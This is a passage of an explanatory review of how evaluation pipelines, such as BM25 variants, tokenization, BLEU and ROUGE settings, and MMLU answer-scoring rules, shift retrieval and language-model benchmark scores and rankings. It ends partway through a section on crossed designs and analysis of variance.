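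BM25 is a scoring formula and doesn't determine which documents get a score. Mühleisen and colleagues used a version that returns only documents containing every query word. *Implementierung von IR-Modellen auf Basis spaltenorientierter Datenbanken oder invertierter Listen* (Stadelmann, Blank and Henrich, 2015) compared this rule with one that requires only one matching word, using 15,284 real queries on Wikipedia. The one-word rule returned results for 97.5% of the queries, and the every-word rule for only 46.2%. Removing very common words (stopwords) and reducing words to their stems, so that "bridges" matches "bridge", raised the every-word rule's share to 92.0%.

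The Open-Source IR Reproducibility Challenge of 2015 made the comparison more systematically. Developers of seven search engines each set up their own software on the same kind of rented server, using Gov2, a collection of about 25 million web pages with 150 queries. They kept their engines' default settings because they couldn't agree on a fair and feasible way to tune them. Five of the engines ran BM25.

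The table gives their mean average precision. To calculate average precision for one query, we take the share of results that are relevant down to the rank of each relevant document, then average these shares. A relevant document that the engine missed counts as zero. The last column shows how many different terms each engine found in the same pages.

| Engine | $k_1$, $b$ | Text processing | Score | Terms in index |
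|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucene | 0.9, 0.4 | Lucene's default for English | 0.3029 | 72.9 million |
| MG4J | 1.2, 0.3 | Porter2 stemmer, all words kept | 0.2994 | 34.9 million |
| ATIRE | 0.9, 0.4 | Stemmer that strips a final "s" | 0.2902 | 39.9 million |
| JASS | 0.9, 0.4 | Uses ATIRE's index | 0.2897 | 39.9 million |
| Terrier | 1.2, 0.75 | Porter stemmer, stopwords removed | 0.2697 | 15.3 million |

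Lucene leads Terrier by 3.3 points, a gap that many researchers would be glad to report for a new method. This was the only statistically significant difference among these BM25 runs. The challenge's organisers seem to have been unsure how much the differences mattered. Lin, Crane and colleagues write of a large range in scores, while Arguello, Crane and colleagues (2015), in *Report on the SIGIR 2015 Workshop on Reproducibility, Inexplicability, and Generalizability*, describe the same figures as showing "only minimal difference".

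Terrier's other results show how such a gap could become an apparent gain. Its developers also ran DPH, a ranking formula with no settings to tune, which scored 0.2994. Someone who worked only in Terrier could report that DPH beats BM25 by 3.0 points, even though DPH scores 0.4 points lower than Lucene's BM25.

Lin, Crane and colleagues suspected that most of the variation came from what they call uninteresting differences in cleaning, tokenization, stemming and stopwords. Their experiment can't confirm this, because $k_1$ and $b$ also varied. Lucene and ATIRE used the same values and still ended up 1.3 points apart, but their formulas also differ slightly. In *Reproducibility is a Process, not an Achievement*, Lin and Zhang (2020) tried to rerun the challenge's code after four years, and most of the runs no longer worked in a modern environment.

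### Eight formulas on the same index

Kamphuis, de Vries and colleagues (2020), in *Which BM25 Do You Mean?*, separated the formula from the text processing by processing each collection once and exporting the index to a database, where changing the formula means editing one expression. They compared the average precision of eight variants on three news collections, all with $k_1 = 0.9$ and $b = 0.4$.

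| Variant | Difference from the original | Robust04 | Core17 | Core18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.2526 | 0.2094 | 0.2465 |
| Lucene | IDF can't be negative; rounds document lengths | 0.2531 | 0.2087 | 0.2495 |
| Lucene, exact lengths | IDF can't be negative | 0.2533 | 0.2094 | 0.2495 |
| ATIRE | Simpler IDF, $\log(N/n_t)$ | 0.2533 | 0.2094 | 0.2495 |
| BM25L | Raises scores of long documents | 0.2542 | 0.1975 | 0.2501 |
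| BM25+ | Adds a fixed bonus for each matching word | 0.2526 | 0.1931 | 0.2447 |
| BM25-adpt | Calculates $k_1$ separately for each word | 0.2571 | 0.2112 | 0.2480 |
| TF-IDF variant | Replaces the $k_1$ formula with nested logarithms | 0.2516 | 0.1932 | 0.2465 |

No two variants differed significantly on any of the collections. On Robust04, the best and worst variants differed by 0.55 points. Lucene's rounding of document lengths to one of 256 values lowered the score by at most 0.07 points.

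I would be a bit more cautious about the Core17 column than the paper, which concludes that the choice of variant doesn't matter. Scores there span 1.8 points, and a non-significant difference doesn't prove that two formulas are equally good. All eight variants also ran with the same $k_1$ and $b$, which may suit some better than others. Still, three of the first four variants, the ones closest to what ordinary search software runs, are practically indistinguishable.

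Lin, Mackenzie and colleagues (2020) tested the text-processing explanation more directly in *Supporting Interoperability Between Open-Source Search Engines with the Common Index File Format*. They ran BM25 in several engines with the same $k_1$ and $b$, first on each engine's own index and then on one shared index. On ClueWeb12B, a collection of web pages, nDCG@10 changed as follows.

| Engine | Own index | Shared index |
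|---|---|---|
| JASSv2 | 0.1132 | 0.1311 |
| PISA | 0.1169 | 0.1345 |
| Terrier | 0.1308 | 0.1321 |
| Anserini (source of the shared index) | 0.1340 | 0.1340 |

The range of the engines' scores shrank from 2.1 points to 0.3. JASSv2 and PISA each gained about 1.8 points without any change to their scoring code. On Robust04, whose news articles need much less cleaning than web pages, the scores were only 0.4 points apart to begin with. None of the differences was statistically significant, even on separate indexes, so the evidence is the size of the convergence.

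A shared index can also change which implementation of a more elaborate method looks better. RM3 is a query expansion method that searches once, adds characteristic words from the top results to the query, and searches again. On Robust04, Terrier's version scored 0.2945 and Anserini's scored 0.2903. When Terrier was run on Anserini's index, its score fell to 0.2887, so its small lead had come from the index.

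Stadelmann and colleagues found similar agreement between systems on medical abstracts. They used the same tools to remove stopwords and stem the text for five systems, although some systems still did their own tokenization. Three of the five scored 0.1904, and Lucene scored lowest, at 0.1837. They attribute Lucene's lower score partly to its rounding of document lengths. Kamphuis and colleagues later tested a newer version of Lucene on news and found that this rounding did no harm.

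How much a single step of text processing matters depends on the language. At the 2015 workshop, a team ran Terrier's BM25 on news in several languages with and without stemming and stopword removal. Arguello and colleagues list the average precision:

| Language | Neither | Stopwords removed | Stemming | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.367 | 0.345 | 0.474 | 0.475 |
| Hungarian | 0.212 | 0.218 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
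| Finnish | 0.346 | 0.339 | 0.434 | 0.428 |
| German | 0.273 | 0.274 | 0.319 | 0.322 |
| Dutch | 0.396 | 0.397 | 0.421 | 0.423 |

Stemming adds more than ten points in Russian and Hungarian, where nouns have many endings, and 2.5 points in Dutch. Removing stopwords makes little difference except in Russian, which has the smallest collection. A team that compares a multilingual embedding model with unstemmed BM25 could therefore report a ten-point advantage in Hungarian that would disappear if BM25 used a standard stemmer. English has fewer word endings, so stemming probably helps less on most benchmarks than these figures suggest. Measuring how much each step contributes requires an experiment that varies all of them together.

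### Titles and word fragments on BEIR

Running BM25 on BEIR also requires deciding how to handle document titles. The original BEIR baseline put title and body in separate fields, scored each with BM25 and added the scores with equal weight. The simpler alternative is to join them into one text.

Kamalloo and colleagues compared these two versions with a third, which splits the joined text into BERT's word fragments (wordpieces) instead of using Lucene's normal English processing. The scores are nDCG@10.

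| Dataset | Separate fields | Joined | Joined, wordpieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID | 0.656 | 0.595 | 0.565 |
| BioASQ | 0.465 | 0.523 | 0.419 |
| Touché-2020 | 0.367 | 0.442 | 0.466 |
| FEVER | 0.753 | 0.651 | 0.658 |
| Quora | 0.789 | 0.789 | 0.730 |
| Average of all 18 | 0.429 | 0.424 | 0.404 |

Joining the fields lowers BM25's average score by only half a point, but it lowers the FEVER score by 10.2 points and raises the Touché-2020 score by 7.5. On FEVER, the dense model TAS-B scores 0.733 with split documents. It trails BM25 by 2.0 points if the fields are separate and leads by 8.2 if they are joined, so a paper on fact checking could find either model better, depending on which version of BM25 it used. On average over all 18 datasets, TAS-B trails the first version of BM25 by half a point, ties with the second and leads the third by 2.0 points.

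Wordpiece tokenization lowers the average by another two points. Kamalloo and colleagues explain that the tokenizer often splits long, informative words into fragments that also occur in unrelated words.

The weaker baseline is still arguably the right one for testing whether learned weights are better than BM25's. uniCOIL uses BERT to learn a weight for each wordpiece in a document, so BM25 on wordpieces is the closest comparison, and uniCOIL beats it by 2.4 points. For someone deciding whether to replace an existing search engine, the relevant baseline is the best BM25 available, and uniCOIL is 0.1 points behind it.

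### When the query is as long as a document

Kamphuis and colleagues left out $k_3$ because search engines rarely use it. That was reasonable for news searches, but their finding therefore doesn't cover differences in how BM25 treats the query, and these differences mattered on BRIGHT.

BRIGHT's queries are often whole forum posts or mathematical problems. Their average length ranges from 44 tokens in one task to 200 in another. When Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues ran BM25 on them in Anserini and Pyserini, they got an average nDCG@10 of 13.7 (out of 100), while BRIGHT's developers had published 14.5. The developers' code turned out to apply BM25 weighting to the query as well as the document, a detail that the paper on BRIGHT hardly documented. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues call this version query-side BM25:

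$$\sum_{t \in D \cap Q} \text{IDF}(t)^2 \cdot \frac{(k_1+1)\,tf_{t,D}}{tf_{t,D}+k_1\,\ell(D)} \cdot \frac{(k_1+1)\,tf_{t,Q}}{tf_{t,Q}+k_1\,\ell(Q)}, \qquad \ell(x) = 1-b+b\,\frac{|x|}{L}$$

The formula treats the query like another document, so each repeat of a query word adds less to the score, as it does for document words. It also applies IDF twice, once for the query and once for the document, which strongly favours rare words.

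Suppose a long question about a robot contains "robot" ten times and "quaternion" once, with IDFs of 2 and 8. In a document of average length, a single occurrence of "robot" adds $10 \times 2 = 20$ points under Lucene's rule, and one of "quaternion" adds 8. If the query is also that length, query-side BM25 gives "robot" $2^2 \times 1.74 = 7.0$ points and "quaternion" $8^2 = 64$. The ranking now depends mostly on "quaternion", which helps if the answer is about quaternions but hurts if the person asking mentioned them only in passing.

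With query-side weighting and exact document lengths, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues reproduced the published average of 14.5 and came within 0.2 points on every task. With Lucene's rounded lengths the average was slightly higher, at 14.8. The effect varied widely across tasks:

| BRIGHT task | Average query length (tokens) | Standard BM25 | Query-side BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony (a rare programming language) | 46 | 4.3 | 7.9 |
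| TheoremQA (finding theorems) | 51 | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| Economics | 88 | 16.5 | 15.2 |
| LeetCode (programming problems) | 176 | 24.7 | 25.0 |
| Robotics | 200 | 10.9 | 13.9 |

The two versions give almost the same results for queries under 16 tokens. Above that, the differences grow with query length, mostly in favour of query-side weighting, then shrink again for very long queries, where the length correction starts to dominate. This pattern holds for individual queries, but a task's average query length doesn't predict which version scores higher. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues recommend query-side weighting for queries of about 16 to 256 tokens.

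This version of BM25 isn't better in general. It lowered the BEIR average from 42.5 to 40.9, a significant loss, and lost 2.2 points on MIRACL's 18 languages. Its 1.1-point gain on BRIGHT was not significant at the paper's strict threshold (p = 0.056, with 0.005 required). Averaging its normalized scores with those of standard BM25 is safer. This scored 14.8 on BRIGHT, a significant gain over standard BM25, and left BEIR at 42.5.

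The choice of BM25 baseline determines whether a model that scores close to BM25 appears to beat it. The BGE embedding model averages 13.8 on BRIGHT, just ahead of standard BM25 but a full point behind the query-side version. The choice hardly matters for models trained on reasoning-heavy searches. Diver-Retriever-4B scores 29.1 and Reason-Embed-4B scores 36.9, which are 14 and 22 points above the query-side version.

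### Decades of weak baselines

Researchers may also choose a baseline that is easy to beat. *A Reproducibility Study of Information Retrieval Models* (Yang and Fang, 2016) summarizes two 2009 studies by Timothy Armstrong and colleagues. The first ran five public search systems on nine test collections and found no evidence that ranking methods had improved between 1994 and 2005. The second, *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, reviewed results published at two major conferences between 1998 and 2008. Many papers reported improvements, but their baselines were generally weak, and the field as a whole had not measurably improved.

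These papers' scores weren't necessarily wrong. When Yang and Fang reimplemented 21 ranking formulas, most of their results were close to the published ones. Only one formula did consistently worse than its paper had reported. A series of papers can each report a reproducible gain over the same old baseline without any of them improving on the others.

A new model's gain over BM25 may also overlap with the gain from RM3, a non-neural technique. On Robust04, adding RM3 to Anserini's BM25 raises average precision from 0.2531 to 0.2903. A model that scored 0.285 would beat plain BM25 by more than three points but still score below BM25 with RM3. Adding the model to BM25 with RM3 might help a little, or not at all if the model and RM3 recover the same matches that BM25 misses.

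Wei Yang, Kuang Lu and colleagues examined this for neural ranking models in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019). They collected published results on Robust04 and found no upward trend over time. The best score was about ten years old, and no recent neural model came close to it. They then used five neural models to rerank the results of a strong non-neural baseline, and only one produced a significant improvement. They concluded that some of the reported gains were illusory, though neural ranking had merit. Those models predate the widespread use of BERT for search and had little training data, so the result is weak evidence about current embedding models.

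One of the founding papers of dense retrieval also used a weak BM25 baseline. Karpukhin and colleagues reported in 2020 that their Dense Passage Retriever (DPR) beat BM25 on most of their question-answering datasets. Xueguang Ma, Kai Sun and colleagues reran the released models with independently written code in *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever* (2021). The table shows the percentage of questions for which at least one of the first 20 passages contained an answer. The DPR results are for the model trained on several datasets.

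| Dataset | BM25, original | BM25, replication | DPR, original | DPR, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59.1 | 62.9 | 79.4 | 79.5 |
| TriviaQA | 66.9 | 76.4 | 78.8 | 78.9 |

DPR's own scores were reproduced almost exactly, but the stronger BM25 baseline cut DPR's lead on TriviaQA from 11.9 points to 2.5. On Natural Questions, DPR still led by 16.6 points, so the main claim held there, though with a smaller margin.

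The weak baseline had also hidden a real gain from combining DPR with BM25. In the original paper, the combination scored 78.0 on Natural Questions, slightly below DPR alone, which suggested that adding word matching did not help. In the replication, the combination scored 82.6.

A harsher test of neural gains on BEIR is to give BM25 whichever of Kamalloo and colleagues' three versions scores highest on each dataset. This is an unfair advantage, because it means choosing the version using the test answers. BM25's average would rise from 0.429 to 0.442, well above TAS-B's 0.424 but still below the 0.448 of Contriever, another dense model, and more than three points below SPLADE's 0.474. A slightly better BM25 might erase Contriever's lead.

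## Have the same problems been measured elsewhere in language evaluation?

Researchers in machine translation, summarization and language modelling also rank systems by automatic scores, and they often copy their competitors' scores from earlier papers. Several teams have rescored the same outputs or rerun the same models to measure how much the scores depend on the evaluation software.

### Lowercasing a translation can raise its score

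BLEU, the usual metric for machine translation, measures how many of the words and short phrases in a system's output also appear in a human translation, called the reference. Let $p_n$ be the share of the output's $n$-word phrases that the reference also contains, counted over the whole test set. BLEU combines the shares for phrases of one to four words:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

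The factor $BP$ lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

The software has to split both texts into tokens before it can count matches. Suppose the reference is "The Minister said no." and the output is "the minister said no."

| Preparation of both texts | Matching tokens | Matching pairs of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Split at spaces only | 2 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
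| Full stop split off as its own token | 3 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| Full stop split off, everything in lower case | 5 of 5 | 4 of 4 |

In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored one system's translations from a 2017 competition, covering 12 translation directions, with three common ways of splitting the text into tokens. The highest and lowest scores for each direction differed by 0.5 to 1.8 points, and by about 1.0 on average. From German to English, the same translations scored 31.2 with a popular tokenizer and 33.0 with the competition's official one. Ignoring capital letters raised the second score to 34.2. With the official tokenizer, ignoring case added about 0.8 points on average, slightly less than the average difference due to the choice of tokenizer, although Post calls case the biggest factor.

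Some mistakes have a larger effect on scores. Older translation systems often replaced rare words with a single "unknown" token. If a researcher accidentally does the same to the reference translation, every "unknown" in the output can match one in the reference. This would have raised the English-to-Finnish score from 22.2 to 25.4. Post began looking into the problem partly because his own software had been altering the references, which changed his scores by half a point.

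Readers usually can't correct for these differences. Post tried to identify the settings used in seven influential papers but couldn't for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network behind today's language models.

He therefore released sacreBLEU, a program that downloads the official references and does all the tokenizing itself, so that users never handle the reference. It also prints a signature to put in the paper, a line of short codes, one for each setting. Post's example records that the program kept capital letters, scored English-to-German translations against one reference, used exponential smoothing (a way to handle phrase lengths with no matches), took the 2014 test set and the official "13a" tokenizer, and was version 1.2.10. The test set matters because that English-to-German set has two versions, of 2,737 and 3,004 sentences, and many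 researchers didn't know this. In the version 2 example on sacreBLEU's project page, the signature no longer includes the test set or the languages, so authors have to state those separately.

SacreBLEU only helps if both sides of a comparison use it. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) reviewed 769 papers from 2010 to 2020. In the last two years of that period, nearly 40% of the papers compared their systems with scores copied from earlier work, and some of those did not use sacreBLEU.

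Comparing a new score with one copied from another paper can reverse a ranking if the two were computed differently. Marie and colleagues rescored the output of a Japanese-to-English system from a 2020 competition after normalizing punctuation and splitting the text more aggressively, in both the output and the reference. This raised its BLEU score from 25.5 to 27.8. The system with the competition's highest BLEU score had 26.6 under the standard settings. A team could therefore copy that 26.6, score its own system with the extra processing, and report a 1.2-point lead for a system that was 1.1 points behind under the standard settings.

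Choosing a metric that depends less on tokenization also helps. The same change raised chrF, which compares sequences of characters, only from 0.536 to 0.541. But even with a carefully chosen metric and settings, a fault in the output can distort the score. When Marie and colleagues replaced one sentence of the Japanese-to-English output with the same token repeated 10,000 times, BLEU fell by 6.8 points.

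### Summaries and faulty scoring packages

ROUGE does a similar job for summaries. In its simplest form, it counts the words that a system's summary shares with a human-written one, then combines the fraction of the system's summary that matches with the fraction of the human summary that is covered. Many versions offer optional stemming. If the human summary is "the council approved the budgets" and the system writes "council approves budget", only "council" matches and the combined score is 0.25. With stemming, all three words match and the score is 0.75. If a paper reports only "ROUGE-1", readers can't tell whether it used stemming.

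*Rogue Scores*, Max Grusky's 2023 review of more than two thousand papers that used ROUGE, found that most left out settings needed to reproduce their scores. Thousands of papers also used unofficial packages with software errors that made the scores wrong. Because papers rarely cite the package they used, readers mostly can't tell which published scores are affected.

Two BLEU scores computed with different tokenizers can both be correct calculations of what the researchers specified, but a faulty ROUGE package returns the wrong score even if the paper reports every setting. Researchers who use the same faulty package may reproduce each other's scores exactly, as users of the titled MS MARCO corpus could. To find the error, somebody has to run the package and the original ROUGE program on the same summaries.

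### Three ways to mark one exam question

MMLU is a four-option multiple-choice test for language models, covering 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. In 2023, users of Hugging Face's public Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that LLaMA-65B, then its top model, scored much lower on MMLU there than in the paper that introduced the model. The company's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the evaluation code. Hugging Face tested eight models with three programs: the original code from MMLU's developers, Stanford's HELM, and EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness, which the leaderboard used.

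One of the questions is "How did the 2008 financial crisis affect America's international reputation?" The right answer is A, "It damaged support for the US model of political economy and capitalism". Option D is "It reduced global use of the US dollar". The original code and HELM both begin with a line saying that multiple-choice questions about US foreign policy follow. The Harness leaves this line out and puts the word "Choices:" before the options. All three show the model five worked examples before the question.

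The programs then read the model's answer in different ways:

- The original code compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token, and picks the highest.
- HELM lets the model write its answer, which must be the correct letter.
- The Harness, in the version used at the time, compares the probabilities of the full answers, each with its letter and text.

The same model can be right or wrong on this question, as some invented probabilities show. Suppose the most likely next token is "The", with a probability of 0.40, and the letters have the probabilities below. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each word of an answer is one token and lowers the log probability by 0.5.

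| Answer | Probability of the letter | Log probability of the full answer | Divided by its length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (12 words, correct) | 0.30 | −7.2 | −0.55 |
| B (11 words) | 0.10 | −7.8 | −0.65 |
| C (10 words) | 0.05 | −8.0 | −0.73 |
| D (8 words) | 0.05 | −7.0 | −0.78 |

The original code marks the model right because A is the most likely of the four letters. HELM marks it wrong because the model starts its answer with "The". Comparing the probabilities of the full answers also makes it wrong, because D is shorter and so fewer token probabilities are multiplied together. Dividing each answer's log probability by its length, as some evaluators do, would make it right again.

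The real scores differed by up to 15 points:

| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.470 | 0.471 | 0.377 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.351 | 0.339 | 0.342 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.350 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |

The ranking also changed. Falcon-40B came third with the original code and HELM but first with the Harness, almost four points ahead of LLaMA-65B. With the original code and HELM, the models at the bottom of the table, Falcon-7B and GPT-NeoX-20B, scored close to the 0.25 expected from guessing, but with the Harness they scored about 0.34. The Harness thus gave strong models lower scores than the other two programs did, and weak models higher ones. One possible reason for the higher scores is that a weak model may prefer a sensible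 answer text without having learned to connect it with a letter.

Hugging Face didn't vary the prompt and the marking rule separately, so the comparison can't show exactly how much each contributed. But the original code and HELM use nearly the same prompt with different marking rules, and their scores were never more than 2.4 points apart. This suggests that the Harness's scores differed because of its use of full answers, its missing first line, or both. EleutherAI's contributors soon changed the Harness to match the original code, and the leaderboard's operators began rerunning all the models.

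Even when the evaluation code matches, scores can be hard to compare because developers choose the prompts for the results they publish. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) listed non-standard prompting as an obstacle to comparing MMLU scores, with Google's announcement of Gemini Ultra as an example. Stanford ran every model with the same simple prompts and published all the prompts and predictions, so readers can check individual answers as well as the average.

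### The same recipe with different questions

Some problems may be visible in individual answers but not in an average score. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) built a common format for storing evaluation results, including each model's answer to each question where available. To show its use, they reran three older language models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared their results question by question with those Stanford had published.

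They matched questions by full text and correct answer rather than by number. This worked for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark. The other three all involved Entity-Matching, a task in which the model decides whether two product listings describe the same product. The published run and the new one each had 1,000 questions with the same identifiers, but the two runs had no questions in common.

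The cause was a change in pandas, a Python library for handling tables. HELM builds a table of product pairs and draws a random sample with a fixed seed, which determines the row numbers to take. A newer version of pandas puts the rows in a different order, so the same row numbers contain different pairs. For example, if the seed selects rows 2 and 5, the sample is B and E when the table is ordered A, B, C, D, E, but D and A when the order is reversed. Batzner and colleagues confirmed the cause by running HELM with both the old and new versions of pandas. A fixed seed makes a sample repeatable only if everything before the sampling step stays the same, which also applies to embedding tasks that sample texts.

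A second mismatch came from the software and computers used to run Pythia. On a test of logical reasoning in plain English, the published answers were all empty and scored zero, while the new answers had text and scored low but above zero. Answers were set to end at the first line break. The published run used an outside company's service, where every answer began with a line break, so HELM cut off everything the model wrote. Batzner and colleagues ran the model locally with a different program and didn't have this problem, although the prompts and documented settings were the same.

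Not every disagreement is an error. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the published and new scores agreed for about 92% of the comparisons with all three models. This test deliberately samples answers at random. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right on a question, two independent runs agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If $p = 0.04$ on every question, for example, the expected agreement is 92.3% even when nothing has gone wrong. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the published records store one answer per question and the new ones store five, but random sampling can explain most of the gap.

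Batzner and colleagues measured agreement on individual answers, which doesn't show whether the ranking of the three models changed. Their perplexity example shows how software can change the size of the gap between models without changing which one scores better. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so lower is better. It equals $e^{\mathcal{L}/N}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's total loss on the text and $N$ is the number of tokens in some programs and the number of words in others.

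| Model | Perplexity per token | Perplexity per word |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |

Llama-2's perplexity is 50% lower than OPT's per token but only 28% lower per word. These figures imply that Llama-2's tokenizer produces about 1.28 tokens per word and OPT's about 1.05, so Llama-2's loss is averaged over more tokens. If someone compressed Llama-2 and compared its perplexity of 5.6 per token with the published 8.79 per word for the original model, compression would seem to have improved the model.

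Readers can find such differences only if they know how each score was produced, and they usually don't. In Batzner and colleagues' collection of results for more than 22,000 models, 98% of the entries don't identify the service that ran the model.

### When standardizing the pipeline reorders the models

The strongest evidence on rankings comes from tests of cybersecurity knowledge. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, examined eight benchmarks with 48,662 questions, using ten models that included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four models specialized for security. They followed each score from the dataset to the final average and found 15 kinds of failure. A single choice could move a model's score by more than 80 points:

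| Model and test | Original score | Cause | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, SecEval | 0.3% | Answers limited to 5 tokens, but the service requires a limit of at least 16 | 81.4% |
| Primus-Merged, RedSage-Bench | 0.3% | The whole output must equal the correct letter | 80.0% if it only has to begin with it |
| Gemma-4, tracing flaws to their root cause | 100.0% | Unreadable answers left out of the total | 0.2% if they count as wrong |

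In the first case, the service rejected every request, and the evaluation code searched the error messages for answers. The 0.3% came from letters in those messages that happened to match the correct answers. In the third case, the code could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers, and both were correct. That is 100% of the readable answers but 0.2% of all answers, and neither figure is a good measure of what the model knows. With standardized settings, the model scored 70.9%.

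Typical effects are often much smaller than in these extreme cases. Different rules for extracting an answer changed one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median change among affected models was 1.3. Smaller errors may do more damage because they are harder to spot. A researcher will investigate a score of 0.3% but will probably believe one that is three points too low.

The way an evaluator reads a model's answer still affects its score, as it did for MMLU in 2023. On RedSage-Bench, Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% and Gemma-4 scored 45.7% when the models had to write their answers. When the evaluator compared the probabilities of the options instead, Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and Gemma-4 scored 86.6%, so Qwen's 40-point lead became a 27-point deficit.

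Berriche and colleagues then reran all ten models with standardized prompts, generation settings and scoring, without changing the questions or the correct answers. The next table shows the results for the 100 computer-security questions in MMLU, in the version where the models write their answers.

| Model | Original score (rank) | Standardized score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Primus-Nemotron (specialized) | 87 (1) | 76 (8) |
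| RedSage-Qwen3 (specialized) | 81 (2) | 82 (6) |
| Foundation-Sec (specialized) | 80 (3) | 76 (9) |
| Llama-3.3 | 78 (4) | 81 (7) |
| GPT-5.4 | 74 (5) | 87 (4) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70 (6) | 90 (1) |
| Primus-Merged (specialized) | 66 (7) | 74 (10) |
| Gemma-4 | 59 (8) | 90 (2) |
| Qwen3.6 | 57 (9) | 88 (3) |
| GPT-OSS | 36 (10) | 86 (5) |

Specialized models take the first three places with the original pipeline, but general models take the first five with the standardized one. The apparent evidence for training on security data therefore depends on the pipeline. The rank correlation between the two orders is −0.47. On the other seven benchmarks it ranges from 0.03 to 0.73, so the rankings changed there too, but less.

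Nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. The exception was GPT-5.4, apparently only because the rank comparison doesn't use its original SecEval score of 0.3%. With that score, it would have risen from last place to first.

The MMLU set has only 100 questions, so each score is uncertain by up to about 7.5 points and the order of neighbouring models means little. Large changes in rank are more reliable. When Berriche and colleagues resampled the questions 5,000 times, every change of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples.

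The standardized ranking isn't necessarily correct, because it relies on a language model to read the answers and on choices that other evaluators could reasonably make differently, such as whether to give partial credit. To check how much the language model's reading mattered, Berriche and colleagues applied one simple automatic rule to both the old and the new outputs. On five of the eight benchmarks, changes in the evaluated models' outputs altered the ranking more than switching from the rule to the language model did, so that switch can't account for all of the reordering.

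Better documentation alone would often not have prevented these problems. The paper on the CyberMetric benchmark says models should choose their words with some randomness, but the released code always takes the most likely word. Switching between the two changed Primus-Merged's score by 40 points. Across the eight benchmarks, Berriche and colleagues could not reproduce 44 of 72 pipeline settings from the documentation alone. Embedding models don't write answers, so they avoid the problems with stop signals and answer extraction. But their scores similarly depend on the instruction before the text and on how the evaluator turns vectors into a score.

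## How can one test whether a gain comes from the method?

When a paper changes both the method and the pipeline, the most direct test is to run both methods under both pipelines, which statisticians call a crossed design. The table shows two invented cases, with nDCG@10 multiplied by 100. In both, a paper reports 45.0 for its new method in a new pipeline and 42.0 for the old method in the old pipeline, a gain of 3.0 points.

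| Run (invented scores) | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old method, old pipeline | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| New method, old pipeline | 42.6 | 40.5 |
| Old method, new pipeline | 43.6 | 42.5 |
| New method, new pipeline | 45.0 | 45.0 |

In case 1, the new method leads by 0.6 points in the old pipeline and 1.4 in the new one. The average, 1.0, is the method effect. Switching to the new pipeline adds 1.6 points to the old method and 2.4 to the new one, so the pipeline effect, also an average, is 2.0. The two effects always add up to the published gain, so the method accounts for 1.0 of the 3.0 points.

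The interaction is the difference between the method's leads in the two pipelines:

$$\underbrace{(45.0 - 43.6)}_{\text{lead in new pipeline}} - \underbrace{(42.6 - 42.0)}_{\text{lead in old pipeline}} = 0.8$$

In case 2, the new method loses by 1.5 points in the old pipeline and wins by 2.5 in the new one. The method effect is 0.5, the average of that loss and that win, and the interaction is 4.0. Neither pipeline produces a half-point gain. With an interaction this large, no single figure describes the gain, so the paper has to report one for each pipeline.

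Large interactions also occur in practice. For example, training with titles on MS MARCO helped or hurt SPLADE depending on whether the test passages had titles. *Towards an Anatomy of IR System Component Performances* (Ferro and Silvello, 2017) reports a more extreme case. It compared ranking formulas on news articles, including BM25 and Dirichlet, which ranks documents by how likely their word frequencies make the query. With a stop list (a list of stopwords to remove) and a stemmer, BM25 scored higher than Dirichlet in average precision, 0.238 to 0.197. Without either, it scored lower, 0.158 to 0.191. BM25's average lead is 0.4 points, and the interaction is 7.5 points.

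Some combinations in a crossed design don't make sense because some models need their own settings, such as E5's prefixes. Unequal tuning can also reintroduce a confound, even when all four runs are correct.

### Many components at once

The comparison of BM25 and Dirichlet changed the stop list and the stemmer together, so it can't show which of them mattered. To separate their effects, an experimenter has to run every combination. In an earlier paper, *A General Linear Mixed Models Approach to Study System Component Effects*, Ferro and Silvello (2016) did this with five stop-list options (including no stop list), five stemming options (including no stemming) and 16 ranking models. They ran the resulting 400 systems on the 50 queries and 528,000 news documents of TREC 8, a search evaluation from 1999.

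They then used analysis of variance, which splits each score into a sum of effects. For query $i$, stop list $j$, stemmer $k$ and ranking model $l$,

$$Y_{ijkl} = \mu + \tau_i + \alpha_j + \beta_k + \gamma_l + (\text{interactions of } \alpha, \beta, \gamma) + \varepsilon_{ijkl}$$

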